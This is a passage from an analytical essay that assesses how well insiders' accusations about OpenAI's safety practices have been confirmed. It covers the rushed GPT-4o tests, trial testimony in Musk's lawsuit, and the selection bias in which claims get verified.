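OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." All three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

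A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the team had finished the tests in a single week, but on a "squeezed" schedule. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with Murati and other executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The representative also said that the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results, and added, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

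The two sides agreed that the tests took a week and that time was short, but disagreed about whether a week was enough. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. The fallback plan is a good reason to think that the tests could have changed what OpenAI released. The advisory group's lack of time is a reason for doubt, since a rushed group might miss a warning sign. The party is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff expected the model to pass.

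Held also mentioned extensive external testing. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's published account of the model's safety work, describes more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. They worked with various versions of the model from early March to late June, so they had about ten weeks before the launch and six after. This supports Held's statement but doesn't answer the complaint, which concerned different tests.

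Alongside criticism of the GPT-4o launch, Warren and Trahan also quoted William Saunders, a former employee who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders had resigned in February, before even the outside testing of GPT-4o began, so he could not have seen as an employee how OpenAI tested it. His remark may be accurate about earlier models.

### Campbell's concessions and the verdict

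OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell at the trial, so they could challenge her account in a way they couldn't with the refused brief. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she acknowledged that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build artificial general intelligence, but added that building it without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had joined to pursue. The Mendocino Voice reported a more limited concession, that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The reports are compatible if she meant that benefiting humanity did not require OpenAI to build the technology itself.

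Campbell also said that Musk's xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This was awkward for Musk's side, which had called her, so it is less likely that she had shaped her testimony to help him. But like her reason for signing the 2023 letter, the remark is only a comparison, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models. Her concession about funding is even less relevant to safety practice, because a company can need billions of dollars and still wait for a review board's approval.

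On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

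The verdict neither confirms nor refutes Campbell's testimony on safety. Jurors had to reject Musk's claims if he had missed the three-year deadline, whether or not they believed the testimony. Gonzalez Rogers had said that the case came down to credibility, but the jurors did not have to say whom they believed. Even a victory for Musk would have settled little about safety tests, since his claims concerned a charity's assets and promises. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* observed during the trial that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

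### Documents, admissions and named witnesses

| Claim | Who made it public | Company's answer | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements threatened the equity of former staff who criticised OpenAI | Vox | OpenAI released former staff from the terms | Leaked documents and OpenAI's statements |
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without the required review | Kokotajlo, by name, in the New York Times | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Microsoft's admission |
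| OpenAI closed the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams | Former staff and the press | It offered staff other jobs | Public departures and sworn testimony |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a week | Three unnamed people, in the Washington Post | The week was sufficient but the timing was "squeezed" | The company representative's admission |

Individuals supplied the details behind these confirmations, which companies could admit or deny and reporters could investigate. None of the confirmations depended on the text of a collective letter. The Right to Warn letter came closest to being an exception, on the exit agreements, but Vox had already exposed those agreements. The 2025 brief was mainly about nonprofit control.

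Being right about India should also make Kokotajlo somewhat more believable on other matters. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that he is a careful source, whose specific claims are right 90% of the time, or a careless one, whose claims are right 50% of the time. One confirmed claim would then raise the chance that he is careful from 50% to 64%. That is a reason to put more trust in his other specific claims about events he was in a position to know about. It is a much weaker reason to trust his predictions about AI, and almost no reason to trust the twelve people who signed the letter with him.

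Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported emails in which staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The emails are strong evidence that employees raised the concern, though the employees could have been wrong. A few days later, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and published an essay under his own name. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Robinson was well placed to judge, but his claim is too broad for anyone to confirm in the way Microsoft confirmed the release in India.

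### Did the letters bring the witnesses forward?

A defender of the letters could reply that their value lies in their effects, because a group statement attracts reporters and legislators and makes it easier for individuals to say more. There is some evidence for this. The Times published Kokotajlo's allegation about India in its story on the Right to Warn group, and Microsoft's admission followed. Schatz and colleagues cited that story in their questions to OpenAI, Grassley cited the letter in his own questions, and Saunders attached the letter to his Senate testimony. The senators' questions led OpenAI to describe the 20% promise in writing.

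There is much less evidence that the letter prompted new witnesses to come forward. That June, Platformer traced the wave of public criticism to the resignations of Sutskever and Leike in May. OpenAI also released former staff from their non-disparagement terms in May, which could have encouraged people to talk even without the letter. The three people who described the GPT-4o tests still feared retaliation, and the Post did not credit the letter with persuading them to speak. Campbell testified because Musk's lawyers called her. They may have noticed her name on the 2025 brief, but they could have found a former safety employee in other ways.

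Warren and Trahan, like some reporters, attributed words to the letter that its signers did not write. They told Altman that the signers had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", a line they took from the Times story.

The letter probably sped up the questions from Congress, and it may have helped extract Microsoft's admission. That influence adds to the letter's political importance but not to the value of its text as evidence. A reader who has already raised their estimate because of Microsoft's admission should not raise it again because the letter may have contributed to that admission.

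### What nobody has confirmed

Several serious claims still rest mainly on the people who made them.

| Claim | Main support so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI under-resourced its safety work | Saunders's Senate testimony; four unnamed people in The New Yorker | Records of the staff and computing power that teams requested and received |
| One week was too short to test GPT-4o | Three unnamed people in the Washington Post | A longer repeat of the same tests |
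| Altman deliberately kept the India release from the board | Accounts of what he left out of his briefings | Messages showing what he knew and when |
| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled colleagues about it | An assertion by Musk's lawyer | The review records and Altman's messages |
| Hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders's Senate testimony | Security audits from the period |

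Expert testimony about the GPT-4 Turbo claim did not confirm it, though it can look as if it did. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that the claim was true. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice. He had no knowledge of the release, so his answer is evidence about what boards should tolerate, not about whether the review took place.

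Under-resourcing is the most important unconfirmed claim, because too little staff or computing power could weaken every test a company runs. It is also the hardest to confirm, since it combines a fact with a judgment. Company records could show that a team asked for 1,000 chips and received 100. Whether 100 was too few depends on what the team could have learned with the other 900, and safety researchers and product managers would probably disagree about that even if they saw the same records. A broken promise of 20% of computing power would show that OpenAI misled its staff, but not how much computing power the work needed.

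### A selected sample

These four claims became well known partly because someone confirmed them. Claims that turn out to be false or that nobody checks get less publicity, so the four don't show that lab employees' accusations are usually right.

The claims that have been confirmed or disproved can make the full set look more accurate than it is. Suppose employees make 100 specific claims, of which 40 are true. Documents or admissions confirm eight of the true claims (20%), but companies publicly disprove only three of the 60 false ones (5%), because doing so might mean opening their records. Eight of the eleven settled claims, or 73%, would then have proved true, compared with 40% of all the claims. The settled claims would make the full set look less accurate than it is if companies easily disproved false claims and kept the proof of true ones secret.

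Whether a claim is confirmed also depends on what it is about. Hundreds of people received an exit agreement, and the closure of a team is hard to hide, but a manager who refuses a request for more testing time may leave no record outside the company. Confirmed cases will therefore tend to involve contracts, launches and departures, even if most of the problems in a company's safety practice are less visible.

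Fear could make the sample even less representative. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned that colleagues might keep quiet and avoid working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). If they are right, fewer true claims will reach people who could confirm them.

All four confirmed claims concern OpenAI, where most of the named critics had worked. Their disclosures reveal much more about OpenAI than about Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic. A shorter list of confirmed failures at those companies could mean that they had better safety practice, fewer former employees willing to talk, or fewer reporters asking questions.
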